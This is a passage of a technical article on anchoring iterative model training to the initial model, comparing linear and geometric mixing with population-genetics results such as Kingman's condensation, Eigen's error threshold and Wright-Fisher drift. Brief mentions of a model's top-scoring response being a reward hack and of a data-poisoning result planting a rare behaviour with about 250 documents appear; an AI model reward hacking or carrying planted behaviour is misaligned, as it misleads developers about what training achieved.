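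The exponent varies between models. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* (2025) notes that it is N − 2 in the Moran model if death comes before birth in each step. For the Wright-Fisher model it is about 2N. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* (2026) uses this version to study genotypes near maximal fitness, and *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* uses it to study gene regulation. The Wright-Fisher version is an approximation, but Manhart and colleagues find that it stays accurate well beyond very weak selection.

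The overall mutation rate does not affect the share of time the population spends at each genotype, as long as mutation stays rare. Doubling all the mutation rates would only make the population move between genotypes twice as often. Mutation determines π0, which corresponds to the initial model. The anchor weight corresponds to the strength of genetic drift, which is greater in small populations. In an infinite population, the exponent has no limit and fitness can only rise, which corresponds to training without an anchor.

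Sella and Hirsh also describe free fitness, which expresses the balance between selection and drift and is largest in the steady state. It has the same form as average reward minus a KL penalty toward π0, but the underlying processes are very different. Sella and Hirsh's population carries a single genotype almost all the time, so variety appears only over long periods or across many separate populations, whereas a geometrically anchored model has fixed probabilities for all its responses at every moment. Sella and Hirsh show that harmful replacements are as frequent as beneficial ones in the steady state, but an ideal anchored model does not change at all at equilibrium. The formula can therefore predict the distribution that geometric anchoring eventually reaches, but results about how long a population takes to reach its steady state do not apply to the model.

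*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* (2022) criticizes a further step in the analogy with physics, equating population size with inverse temperature. It argues that the probability of a state depends only on the product of the two, so equating them is a choice rather than a discovery. Geometric mixing has a similar ambiguity, because its equilibrium depends only on b/u. A model trained with b = 0.1 and u = 0.05 ends up the same as one trained with b = 1 and u = 0.5, so nobody could recover b and u from the final model alone.

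### Anchoring when people compare responses

In the equilibrium above, each response has a fixed reward. Chen and colleagues study geometric anchoring when a response's success can depend on its competitors. They mainly analyse identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO that maximizes a response's win rate, the probability that people prefer it to an opponent drawn from a pool. A share q of the pool comes from the current model, and the rest from a fixed source. The fitness of a response is then exp(b × win rate).

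Their result on collapse assumes strongly transitive preferences. This means that people's preferences put the responses in a single order, and that if A ranks above B and B above C, people choose A over C at least as reliably as they choose A over B or B over C. The Bradley-Terry model always has this property. Chen and colleagues also require each response to do strictly better than the next one down against at least one opponent. (With cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the probabilities can oscillate instead, as a later section explains.)

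Without an anchor, the top response's probability goes to one. With an anchor, every response keeps a positive probability, but Chen and colleagues prove that the top one eventually has a share of at least

1 − 1 / (exp(b q δ / (2u)) − 1),

where δ is the smallest lead in win rate of any response over the next one down, counting only comparisons with the fixed source. As b q/u grows, this bound approaches one.

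The factor q in this bound is misleading because it comes from a step in the proof that does not follow from their update rule. If q is zero, all opponents come from the fixed source and the win rates are constants, so they act as ordinary rewards and the equilibrium is p0 × exp(b × win rate / u). This equilibrium still concentrates on the top response as b/u grows. Chen and colleagues' parallel theorem for DPO has b/u in place of b q/u.

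The bound also leaves out the initial model. The paper argues that choosing a more diverse initial model cannot prevent concentration in the long run, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. But in geometric mixing, each round adds back exactly as much of the initial log-odds as it removes, so they keep their full weight at equilibrium. Only a large enough b/u can outweigh them, and in the one-in-a-million example b/u is too small at u = 0.05. The theorem for DPO does include the initial log-odds.

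One of the preference tables in Chen and colleagues' paper covers four responses. People prefer the best one to either of two tied responses 73% of the time and to the worst one 88% of the time. With equal initial probabilities, b = 1 and q = 0.5, solving the IPO update for this table gives the best response a probability of 37% at u = 0.5 and 97.6% at u = 0.05. Changing q has little effect. At u = 0.05, the probability is 97.1% when no opponents come from the current model and 98.0% when all of them do.

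The result also depends on the training method. These preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model with reward gaps of 1 and 2. DPO would recover those gaps and, at u = 0.5, give the best response a probability of 78%, compared with 37% under IPO. IPO uses win rates, which lie between 0 and 1, so it compresses large differences in reward.

Chen and colleagues tested their theory by simulation. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people score responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference in scores into a preference. This gave one table of preferences per prompt. They kept the 4,924 tables that were strongly transitive and the 118 that had cycles, discarded the rest, and ran the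 update for 3,000 rounds on each table they kept.

On the transitive tables, the entropy of the final probabilities fell sharply toward zero as b rose or u fell. This supports the theory for preferences somewhat like those of real people, but the simulation applied the update formula directly instead of training a network. It also kept q at one half and varied only b, so it provides no evidence about the effect of sampling from the current model.

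### Restarting and averaging weights

Some recipes return to the initial model without using either formula, for example by starting every round from its weights. In the ideal theory the starting weights make no difference, because the solution depends only on the reference and the rewards. If the reference is also the initial model, each round ends at p0 exp(b r), which is geometric mixing with u = 1. If the reference is the latest model, restarting anchors the result only if training stops before reaching the solution. Similarly, when a restarted model learns to imitate selected outputs of the latest one, the more completely it learns them, the less of the initial model remains.

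Restarting can add a pull toward the initial model, though it is easy to confuse with resetting the reference to the latest model, which removes one.

Another option is to average weights after each round, giving the initial model a share u and the trained model 1 − u. If a model had one adjustable score per response, and its probabilities were proportional to the exponentials of those scores, this would be geometric mixing applied after selection. The anchor then also shrinks the latest round's gain, so the log-odds settle at bΔ(1 − u)/u from their initial value. At u = 0.05 that is 19bΔ, compared with 20bΔ when the anchor comes before selection.

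This is only an approximation, because a real network's log-probabilities are not linear in its weights. It is most reliable when training has moved the weights very little. Fu and Xue propose merging models to remedy the errors that build up in iterative DPO. In this theory, merging acts as an anchor only if every round's merge includes the initial model. An average of recent models changes more slowly than the latest model but can still end up at the reward maximizers.

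### Old responses and new ones

Both kinds of anchor restore responses and also the initial balance among those that are equally rewarded. Suppose the initial model gives two correct answers in a ratio of three to one, and chance in sampling makes them equally common. Ideal rounds without an anchor would preserve the new ratio, but an anchor returns it to three to one. Under geometric mixing at u = 0.05, half of the difference in log-odds disappears in about 14 rounds.

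This works only if the training signal treats the two answers as equal. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) tested a toy problem with 100 possible actions in four equal blocks, two of them rewarded. Standard reinforcement learning with any positive KL penalty toward the initial model kept both rewarded blocks. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has been given a correct answer, collapsed onto the rewarded block that the initial model slightly favoured, whatever the strength of the penalty. The copy favours answers similar to the one it was given, which is more often a common answer than a rare one, so common answers have higher fitness simply because they are common.

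Neither kind of anchor adds responses that the initial model could not give, and in practice neither brings back extremely rare ones. If 5% of a million training examples come from the initial model, a response with an initial probability of one in a trillion has about a one in 20 million chance of appearing among those 50,000 examples.

Mutants resemble their parents, so a natural population can gradually reach types that its distant ancestors would almost never have produced in a single step. Anchoring can restore a valid answer that training suppressed by mistake, but it can't gradually lead to new ones, so any answer better than those the initial model could give has to come from another part of training.

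## How weak can the anchor be before the model collapses?

Linear mixing has a critical anchor weight, u_c, which depends on the initial model's responses and their fitnesses. If the anchor weight u is above u_c, a best response that starts out rare stays rare, but if u is below u_c, its share settles near 1 − u/u_c. Full collapse therefore requires u to be far below u_c, since the best response holds 99% of the probability only when u is about a hundredth of u_c. Geometric mixing, which settles at p0 exp(b r/u), has no critical point.

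### Where linear mixing settles

When the model stops changing, the next round's probabilities equal this round's, so

p(y) = u p0(y) + (1 − u) p(y) w(y)/c,

where c is the mean fitness at equilibrium. Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = u p0(y) / (1 − (1 − u) w(y)/c).

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, derive the same formula for a finite set of responses. It multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor that grows with its fitness. One can also write the fraction as a series, with k short for (1 − u) w(y)/c:

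p(y) = u p0(y) × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …).

The first term is how much probability the anchor added in the latest round. The second is how much remains of the probability it added one round earlier, after a round of selection and dilution. Each later term goes back one more round, to the start of the run.

The only unknown is c, and the probabilities have to add up to one. Their sum falls as c rises, so at most one value of c can work. But c has a lower limit. Call the highest fitness w\*. If c were below (1 − u) w\*, the formula would give the best responses a negative probability. At the limit itself, the probabilities add up to

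u × average of 1/(1 − w/w\*),

with the average taken over the initial model. If this comes to 1 or more, some permitted value of c brings the sum to exactly 1, and the formula describes the equilibrium. If it comes to less than 1, no value of c does, and the formula leaves part of the probability unaccounted for. The critical weight lies on the border between the two cases:

1/u_c = average of 1/(1 − w/w\*).

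### Kingman's condensation

J. F. C. Kingman's 1978 model shows where the missing probability goes. *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities* (Yuan, 2021) describes it as an infinite haploid population under selection and parent-independent mutation, in which a fraction u of each generation draws its fitness from a fixed distribution. Kingman called this the "house of cards" because a mutation destroys what evolution had built. If the fixed distribution is the initial model's, Kingman's model is the same as linear mixing.

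Kingman proved that the population always converges. When u is at least u_c, it converges to the formula above. When u is smaller, it converges to u p0/(1 − w/w\*) plus a lump of probability at the highest fitness, and the size of the lump is

1 − u × average of 1/(1 − w/w\*) = 1 − u/u_c.

This build-up at the top is called *condensation*. Dereich and Mörters (2018) report in *Emergence of Condensation in Kingman's Model of Selection and Mutation* that physicists have compared it to Bose-Einstein condensation, in which part of a very cold gas drops into the lowest energy state.

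Zhao and colleagues arrive at the same inequality from the training side. For choices among a very large pool of candidates, they prove convergence on condition that u is greater than

1 / (average of Q\*/(Q\* − Q)),

where Q is fitness and Q\* its maximum. They need this "nondegenerate fixed point condition" so that their formula for the limit describes a proper distribution. Dividing Q\* and Q\* − Q by Q\* turns it into u > u_c, which is the opposite of Kingman's condition for condensation, apart from the borderline case. Zhao and colleagues do not cite Kingman, but the match takes only this substitution. It also extends their result, since their theorem stops at the critical weight and Kingman's continues below it: training still converges there, with the missing probability at the top.

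For example, let x = w/w\* be the relative fitness, and suppose that in the initial model it has density 2(1 − x) between 0 and 1. Good responses are then scarce, and the top hundredth of the fitness range holds only 0.01% of the probability. The average of 1/(1 − x) is 2, because the factor 1 − x cancels, so u_c is 1/2. At u = 0.2, a share of 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 condenses at the top. The other 0.4 spreads evenly over the whole range, because 0.2 × 2(1 − x)/(1 − x) = 0.4 everywhere.

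No response in this example has a relative fitness of exactly 1, so the condensing share keeps approaching the top without reaching it. After n rounds, selection has reduced a response at distance d below the top by a factor of about exp(−n d) compared with one at the top, so only responses within a few multiples of 1/n of the top still make up much of the condensing share. Dereich and Mörters prove that this share takes the shape of a gamma distribution as it approaches the top. Their theorem assumes that the starting population has even fewer top types than the mutants do, but the same calculation works when the two distributions are the same, as they are here. After 100 rounds, roughly half of the condensing share would have a relative fitness above 0.983, and 95% of it would be above 0.95. A condensed model can therefore still give many different responses, all nearly optimal.

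The critical weight u_c is above zero only if good responses are scarce enough in the initial model. If relative fitness were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of 1/(1 − x) would be infinite and u_c would be zero, so any anchor, however weak, would prevent condensation in Kingman's sense. This would give little protection in practice, because at u = 0.05 the total probability of responses in the top hundredth of the range would still rise from 1% to 77%.

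### One response in a million

In the example from the previous sections, the best response starts with a probability of one in a million, b is 0.1, and every other reward is lower by 1. The others have a relative fitness of exp(−0.1), or 0.905. Leaving out the best response itself, the average of 1/(1 − w/w\*) is about 10.5, so

u_c = 1 − exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.095.

The growth rate of a rare response gives the same number. The rate is (1 − u) × exp(0.1) per round, which is greater than 1 only if u is below 0.095.

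The next table shows where the best response ends up, and compares it with a response that starts at one in a hundred.

| Anchor weight u | Final share, starting at one in a million | Final share, starting at one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| 0.05 | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.09 | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| 0.0952 (critical) | 0.095% | 9.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.0019% | 7.6% |
| 0.20 | 0.00017% | 1.7% |

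The response's initial probability hardly affects its final share when the anchor is weak. With a strong anchor, the final share is proportional to the initial probability, and at u = 0.2 it is about 1.7 times as large in both columns. At the critical weight, the final share is close to the square root of the initial probability.

Training takes many rounds to reach these shares. At u = 0.05, the response that starts at one in a million needs about 250 rounds to get halfway to its final 47.5%. At u = 0.09, it needs about 1,400 to get halfway to its final share, because its probability grows by only 0.6% per round. After 300 rounds, its probability would still be below one in ten thousand, so a developer would have trouble telling this run from one with an anchor above the critical weight.

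The critical weight also depends heavily on how many nearly optimal responses the initial model gives. When b times the reward gap is small, 1 − w/w\* is close to b times the gap, so u_c is roughly b times the harmonic mean of the gaps, which depends mostly on the smallest gaps. Suppose that 90% of the initial model's responses fall short of the best by 1, as before, but the other 10% fall short by only 0.01. At b = 0.1, the critical weight drops from 0.095 to 0.009. An anchor weight of 0.05 now keeps the best response rare, while the combined share of the nearly optimal responses rises from 10% to 56%. The model still moves towards high reward, but the anchor prevents the best response from taking over because of a small advantage in reward.

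This makes training much less fragile than it is with a moving reference. In the earlier example, two answers with equal rewards started at 6% and 2%, and an extra 0.001 of reward for the rarer one would eventually make it take over. If the remaining answers' rewards are lower by 1, b is 1 and u is 0.05, the two answers now settle at about 70% and 23% when their rewards are exactly equal, and at about 65% and 28% with the extra 0.001.

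These figures are for an anchor weight that stays the same in every round. Yuan also studies weights that vary at random between generations. With two types, the better one keeps a lasting share only if the average of log((1 − u) w) is positive, where u is the anchor weight and w is the better type's fitness relative to the other. If each round has a one in ten chance of an anchor weight of 0.65 and otherwise has no anchor, the average weight is 0.065. A steady anchor of that strength would let the one-in-a-million response reach 32%. But the random anchor contributes log(0.35)/10, or −0.105, to the average, which outweighs the 0.1 from selection, so the response stays rare. More generally, Yuan (2019), in *Kingman's House-of-Cards model*, proved that when condensation does occur under random weights, the condensed share is smaller on average than it would be under a steady weight with the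 same mean.

### Eigen's error threshold

The condition (1 − u) w > 1 is also the error threshold of Manfred Eigen, who was studying how the first self-copying molecules could have evolved. In the version that Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, set out, each individual is a string of N zeros and ones, and copying changes each position with probability q. One string, the master sequence, has fitness w, and all the others have fitness 1. An error-free copy has probability (1 − q)^N. If one neglects the rare mutations that restore the master sequence, it can persist only if

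(1 − q)^N × w > 1.

If 1 − u is the probability of an error-free copy, this is the condition for a rare best response to spread. *Error Thresholds in Presence of Epistatic Interactions* (Herrera-Martí, 2025) gives the usual approximation, in which the critical mutation rate equals the fitness advantage. In the one-in-a-million example, the fitness advantage is exp(0.1) − 1, or 0.105, which is close to the exact critical rate of 0.095.

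Above this threshold, a population loses its fittest type, which Eigen and Peter Schuster called the error catastrophe. Biologists worry about that loss, but a developer who suspects that the top-scoring response is a reward hack would want it, and has more to fear from an anchor below the threshold. However, the anchor's effect depends on a response's reward, whether or not the response is a hack. At b = 0.1, a weight of 0.2 keeps out a rare hack with a reward advantage of 1, and also a rare and much better answer with the same advantage.

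For a finite set of responses, the threshold is a steep but smooth change. If the initial model gives every response some probability, linear mixing keeps all of them present at equilibrium, like mutation that can lead from any type to any other. The best response's own w equals w\*, so it contributes an infinite term to the average of 1/(1 − w/w\*), and the strict critical weight is therefore zero. The value of 0.095 comes from leaving that term out. This approximation is good when the best response has an initial probability of one in a million, but poor at one in a hundred, where the table shows a gradual decline.

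Herrera-Martí compares the transition to the one in a magnet. As a magnet warms, its magnetization shrinks continuously and reaches zero at a critical temperature, unless an external field maintains some of it. Mutations that restore the fittest type act like this field. They smooth out the corner at the threshold, and near the threshold a small change in their rate has a very large effect. For a model under linear mixing, the equivalent of this rate is u times the initial probability of the best response.

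Bratus and colleagues show that the transition gets sharper as sequences get longer. They computed the equilibrium for a master sequence ten times as fit as the others, at sequence lengths N of 5, 10, 50 and 100. Under the condition above, the thresholds are error rates of 37%, 21%, 4.5% and 2.3% per position. A random string of length 5 is the master sequence one time in 32, so random copying keeps producing it even far above the threshold. At length 100, the chance is below one in 10³⁰, so random copying almost never produces it.

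### What the anchor costs

Below the critical weight, the load does not depend on the rewards. At equilibrium, the best response satisfies

p = u p0 + (1 − u) p w\*/c.

If the best response has become much more common than it was in the initial model, the term u p0 is negligible. Dividing the rest by p leaves c = (1 − u) w\*, so mean fitness falls short of the maximum by a fraction u, whatever the fitness of the other responses. Geneticists call this Haldane's principle. It holds because the anchor replaces a fraction u of the best response's probability in every round, so that response can keep its share only if its fitness is 1/(1 − u) times the mean.

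Both worked examples are consistent with this. In the continuous example at u = 0.2, mean relative fitness is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. In the one-in-a-million example at u = 0.05, it is 0.475 + 0.525 × 0.905, or 0.95. Hermisson and colleagues generalize the principle to a class of models in which mutations can also restore fitter types. In these models, each type has a fitness and a loss due to mutation, and mean fitness at equilibrium is the highest value of fitness minus loss across all types.

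Above the critical weight, the load is smaller than u. At u = 0.2 in the one-in-a-million example, nearly all responses are ordinary and have a relative fitness of 0.905, so the load is 0.095. The load cannot exceed u at any weight, because c cannot fall below (1 − u) w\*.

The principle applies to fitness, though, and developers usually care about reward. Since fitness is exp(b r), a load of u means that average reward falls short of the maximum by at least −log(1 − u)/b. At u = 0.05 and b = 0.1 this is 0.51, and the actual shortfall in the one-in-a-million example is 0.525. The shortfall has no similar upper limit. Suppose b = 1 and u = 0.05. If the reward for ordinary responses is 1 below the maximum, they hold about 8% of the probability and lower average reward by 0.08. If it is 100 below, they still hold 5% and lower average reward by 5, although the load in fitness is 5% in both cases.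 An anchor with a small weight can therefore lower average reward substantially if it brings back the initial model's occasional terrible answers.

### Choosing among a few candidates

So far, each response has had a fixed fitness. When people pick one of K candidates, its multiplier depends on the competition, and the theory is less complete. Zhao and colleagues prove that training converges to a single equilibrium whenever

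u > (K − 1)/K,

which means more than one half for pairs and more than three quarters for sets of four. Suppose that two versions of the model differ in a fraction d of their probability. One can then pair up their samples so that two sets of K candidates differ with a probability of at most K d. The picks therefore differ with at most that probability, and mixing in the initial model multiplies the difference by 1 − u. If K(1 − u) is below 1, each round brings the two versions closer together, so they all end up in the same place.

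In this range, training also tolerates errors in the rewards. Zhao and colleagues show that, with ρ = K(1 − u), errors of at most η can never shift more than a fraction

η ρ / (4(1 − ρ))

of the probability, however many rounds follow. For pairs at u = 0.6, errors of up to 0.1 shift at most 10% of it. But an anchor this strong means that most of the training data come from the initial model, so the model learns only a little from what people pick. For smaller values of u, Zhao and colleagues leave open whether training converges.

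Wei and colleagues prove convergence under a condition that does not involve K, but it is even more demanding in most cases. With fixed preferences and rewards between −1 and 1, the curated share 1 − u has to be below

1 / (2 exp(2b) (2 + exp(2b))).

Even when selection is extremely weak, the stability condition requires u to be above 5/6. In the main experiments, where b was 5, it would require u to be within about a billionth of 1. Yet at u = 0.9, the image generator kept its ten classes close to equally common for 20 rounds, whether the simulated users started out preferring airplanes or cats. Without an anchor, more than 95% of the images became airplanes when the users started out preferring them. Stability was harder to achieve in the experiment than in the theory with fixed preferences, because the users' tastes also drifted toward what the model produced. Training can evidently be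 stable well outside the mathematical conditions that guarantee it.

The growth rate of a rare response helps with the open range. If all its competitors have the same reward and it beats them by Δ, then picking one of K candidates multiplies its probability by

K exp(b Δ) / (exp(b Δ) + K − 1).

It spreads if this multiplier times 1 − u is greater than 1, which works out to

u < (K − 1)/K × (1 − exp(−b Δ)).

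The second factor is the critical weight for a very large pool, so small pools lower the threshold. With b = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the threshold is 0.048 for pairs, 0.071 for sets of four and 0.095 in the limit. The effect of an anchor weight of 0.05 therefore depends on how people give feedback. The one-in-a-million response ends up at 47% with a very large pool, but at only about 20 in a million with pairs.

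This formula also explains the bound of (K − 1)/K. Picking one of K candidates can multiply a response's probability by at most K, however large its reward advantage, so no rare response can spread above the bound, but one with a high enough reward can spread below it. If the initial model never gives that response, training has two equilibria, one without the response and one in which it is common. A general proof that there is only one equilibrium below the bound would therefore have to assume that the initial model gives the best responses nonzero probability.

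With only two levels of reward, such as right and wrong, training converges for any positive anchor weight. Let x be the total probability of right answers. A set with more right answers among its K candidates is more likely to yield a right pick, but each additional right answer helps less than the one before. The curve of next round's x against this round's x therefore rises with a decreasing slope. If the initial model gives both right and wrong answers, the curve starts above the line where the two values are equal and ends below it, so it crosses the line exactly once, and x moves steadily toward that crossing. Meanwhile, the right answers return to their initial proportions relative to one another. The case with three or more levels of reward remains open.

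These results describe infinitely large samples. For finite samples, *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) finds that without selection the number of examples from the fixed source matters more than their share, and that diversity has no threshold.

### Mixing token by token

Linear mixing, as defined here, takes each whole response in the training data from either the initial model or the selected outputs. A developer could instead average the two models' probabilities for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes in one step. The same anchor weight would then have a much stronger effect on long responses.

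Consider a response of L tokens that the trained model now gives often, and suppose that the initial model would almost never choose any of those tokens at the same points. The response comes out whole only if every token comes from the trained model, which has a probability of (1 − u)^L. To keep its share against ordinary responses, it therefore needs

(1 − u)^L × exp(b Δ) > 1, or u < 1 − exp(−b Δ/L) ≈ b Δ/L.

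This is Eigen's condition with tokens in place of positions. With b = 0.1, Δ = 1 and 500 tokens, the critical weight falls from 0.095 to 0.0002.

That figure overstates the effect for most text, because the two models usually agree on many tokens, and those tokens stay the same whichever model supplies them. The effect depends on the number of places where the initial model would probably have written something else. For example, a response could have an initial probability of one in a million because it contains 20 tokens that the initial model chooses half the time, while the rest of the text is nearly certain. Each of the 20 then reduces the response's probability by a fraction u/2, and the critical weight is about 0.01. This is close to the weight of 0.007 at which the response's probability reached one half under geometric mixing. If such uncertain tokens are equally frequent throughout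 a text, their number is proportional to its length, so the critical weight is inversely proportional to the length. Using one weight for all prompts would then preserve the initial model's variety in long answers while short answers collapsed.

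## How much diversity survives when each round uses a finite sample?

If nothing replaces the responses lost by chance, all but one of a set of equally good responses eventually disappear, in a number of rounds roughly proportional to the sample size. If each round also includes samples from the initial model, diversity settles at a level that depends on the number of these samples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Finite samples also make a rare, better response much less likely to take over, an outcome that is certain in the theory for infinite populations.

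### Losing variety by chance

Suppose all responses have the same reward. In each round, developers draw n responses from the current model and train the next model to reproduce the sample's response frequencies exactly. This is the Wright-Fisher model, with the n sampled responses as the population.

Geneticists measure variety by the heterozygosity, H, which is the probability that two random draws differ. Drawing two responses from the new model amounts to picking two entries from the sample it learned from. With probability 1/n both picks fall on the same entry, and the responses match. Otherwise they are independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability H. On average, each round therefore multiplies H by 1 − 1/n, and after t rounds

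H_t = H_0 (1 − 1/n)^t.

Half of the diversity is gone after about 69 rounds if n is 100, and after about 693 if n is 1,000. Sampling loss alone is too slow to explain the low variety within classes in the earlier experiment that collapsed onto airplanes. With 2,500 images a round, an exact copier would lose only 1% of its diversity in 25 rounds. If the small samples reduced the variety, they did so by making the network copy less accurately.

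*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves the same equivalence for a language model that picks each word independently according to its frequency in a corpus. When the model's output replaces the whole corpus each round, word frequencies follow Wright-Fisher drift. A rare word keeps the same frequency on average, but it is more likely than a common one to vanish from any one series of models.

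Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes. If a word occurs c times in the original data and c is a small part of the total, the chance that it still exists after k rounds is close to

1 − exp(−c g_k),

where g_k lies between 1/k and 3/k. The time to forget a word is thus roughly proportional to its original count. A word with 10 copies has an even chance of lasting about 27 rounds, and one with 100 copies about 285. Suresh and colleagues compared their bounds with models that predict each word from the few before it, trained on Wikipedia text and generating a million tokens per round. The bounds fitted well, even though the proof covers only single words.

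Filtering can speed up the loss of diversity. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) trained a small transformer on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then retrained it on its own output for six generations. Rare words disappeared faster when each generation kept the half of the samples with the highest probability under the model than when it kept a random half. Both methods shrink the sample, but keeping the most probable half also selects for common text. Adding fresh text stopped the decline.

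### Adding samples from a fixed source

Gilestro derives how much diversity remains when each round adds m fresh samples of real data to the n samples from the model. Two draws from the pooled data can fall on the same entry, in which case they match. If they fall on two different entries from the model, they differ with probability H. If at least one entry is fresh, they differ with probability H\*, the diversity of the real data, because in the long run the model's average frequencies equal those of the source. Setting the new diversity equal to the old gives

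H = H\* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²),

and when m is much smaller than n, this is approximately

H = H\* × 2m/(2m + 1).

The sample size n cancels out because a larger sample slows drift but dilutes the fresh samples by the same factor.

| Fresh samples per round | Share of the source's diversity kept | Chance that a type with frequency 1 in 1,000 is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.1% |
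| 10 | 95% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 63% |

Diversity rises smoothly with m, and there is no value at which a line of models switches from collapsing to safe. Gilestro concludes that any quoted threshold reflects a choice about how much diversity to keep.

As the last column shows, a model can keep 95% of its heterozygosity while losing most of its rare responses, because heterozygosity depends mostly on common types. A type with frequency p is among m fresh samples with probability 1 − exp(−mp), so a developer who wants to keep it needs at least about 1/p fresh samples in every round. In one simulation, Gilestro divided 1,000 types into ten topics. Using all the fresh samples on one topic preserved about half of its rare types, whereas spreading them evenly over the ten topics preserved 7%.

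The sample size still determines how long the process takes. Diversity approaches its final level at a rate of about (2m + 1)/n per round, so with ten fresh samples the timescale is about ten rounds if n is 200, but nearly 50,000 if n is a million. In a run of 20 rounds with a million samples each, neither drift nor the fresh samples would noticeably change the proportions of common responses.

### Mutation, migration and the initial model

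The formula is a classic of population genetics. In 1964, Motoo Kimura and James Crow calculated how much variety mutation maintains if every mutation creates a type that has never existed before. For a haploid population of n with mutation rate ν, their answer is

H = 2nν / (1 + 2nν).

The population receives nν mutants per generation, so the formula above applies with m = nν and H\* = 1, because two new mutants always differ. The version with a fixed source is Sewall Wright's island model, in which m migrants arrive from a mainland each generation. Conservation biologists use the rule of thumb that one migrant per generation keeps a small population from becoming too different from the rest. Gilestro points out that this rule is also stated as a number of migrants rather than a share of the population.

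Nothing in the derivation requires the added samples to be real data. They can come from the initial model, and H\* is then the initial model's diversity. This is linear mixing with finite samples. If n now stands for the total number of training examples, an anchor weight of u supplies m = un of them, and the share of the initial diversity that survives is about

2un / (1 + 2un).

How well an anchor protects diversity from drift therefore depends on the sample size as well as the anchor weight. A weight of 0.01 preserves 67% of the initial diversity if each round uses 100 examples, but 99.5% if it uses 10,000.

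The initial model has to supply new samples each round. If developers reuse the same ten responses every time, those ten become the source, and the fine-tuned model can't permanently keep anything else. The initial model also has to remain the source. In Gilestro's simulations, a population that adopted its own collapsed output as the new source never recovered the types it had lost. Real data have the advantage that someone can verify them, while samples from the initial model bring back its mistakes in the same proportion as its good answers.

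The product un also matters under geometric mixing, although geometric mixing adds no samples. Suppose two equally good answers make up nearly all the output, and the initial model gives them equally often. Each round, sampling n responses adds noise with variance 4/n to their log-odds, and the anchor removes a share u of the accumulated deviation. The log-odds then fluctuate around their initial value with a variance of about 2/(un). At un = 50, the typical deviation is 0.2, which is harmless. When un is near 1 or below, one answer can disappear from a sample, and if the model copies the sample exactly, geometric mixing can't bring that answer back.

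### What trained networks do differently

Real networks don't copy exactly. Gilestro ran the same loop with several kinds of network. Two that generate sequences, one recurrent and one feedforward, spread probability onto items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts but kept producing spurious variants. An image-generating variational autoencoder concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster than drift predicts. Gilestro reproduced each error by adding one setting to the copying step. Some mutation toward a prior distribution accounts for the spreading, and a temperature that sharpens the distribution accounts for the concentration.

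The image generator learned to draw 30 kinds of handwritten digits (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses). When each generation learned only from the previous generation's images, the number of kinds fell from 30 to 1 within 15 generations. Adding 10% real digits preserved all 30. In the exact simulation, with 200 samples a round, about 5% real data was enough to keep 95% of the diversity.

For the recurrent network, adding real data kept improving the match with the true distribution over the whole range tested, whereas the formula predicts that the improvement levels off early. Counting the surviving kinds was misleading for this network, because a network that smooths can still produce every kind but in badly wrong proportions.

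These tests support the claim that fresh data counteract drift in trained networks. They are weaker evidence that the number of fresh examples matters rather than their share of the data, which Gilestro checked closely only in simulation. Gilestro cites a parallel from research on data poisoning in language models, where about 250 documents were enough to plant a rare behaviour whether a model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion, even though the biggest models trained on much more text. But learning a behaviour in one training run is different from keeping it through many rounds of resampling.

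### Equally good answers

Selection never changes the relative proportions of equally rewarded responses, but drift does, and nothing in the reward corrects it. In the earlier example with two tied answers, ideal rounds with a moving reference leave them at 75% and 25%. With finite samples and no anchor, one of the two eventually disappears. The more common answer survives in 75% of runs and the rarer one in 25%, so the ideal limit matches the average over many runs but not the outcome of any single run. Once the worse answers are gone, it takes about 1.1n rounds on average for only one answer to remain.

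Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe the same problem in reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. Any distribution over correct answers earns the maximum reward, whether it repeats one answer or spreads evenly over all of them, so chance and the details of the optimizer determine which distribution training produces. They tested this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that draws a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one by comparing its reward with the group's average. In a toy problem with three correct answers that began equally likely, training settled on one of them at random.

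They also point out that an answer with a probability far below 1/K will usually be missing from a group of K responses, and conclude that it cannot recover. This is slightly too strong, because under pure drift an occasional large gain balances the many small losses on average, though few runs last long enough to include one. To counter the loss, they add a penalty that favours the rarer correct answers in each group. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this raised the chance of solving an AIME 2024 mathematics competition problem within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points.

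Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, argue that how variety disappears depends on the training method. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, samples worked solutions and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. In their analysis, it favours whichever correct solution is already most common, so one solution takes over even without noise. GRPO is neutral between correct solutions and loses them through drift. DPO pushes their probabilities toward equality, although noise can still make them unequal.

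In a simulation with 12 possible solutions, eight of them correct, STaR collapsed almost at once. With GRPO, one solution came to dominate after a median of about 4,700 steps when the batch size was 16, but this didn't happen within 5,000 steps in any run with a batch size of 64. These results are consistent with drift, which should take four times as long when the batch is four times as large, but the runs were too short to confirm that ratio.

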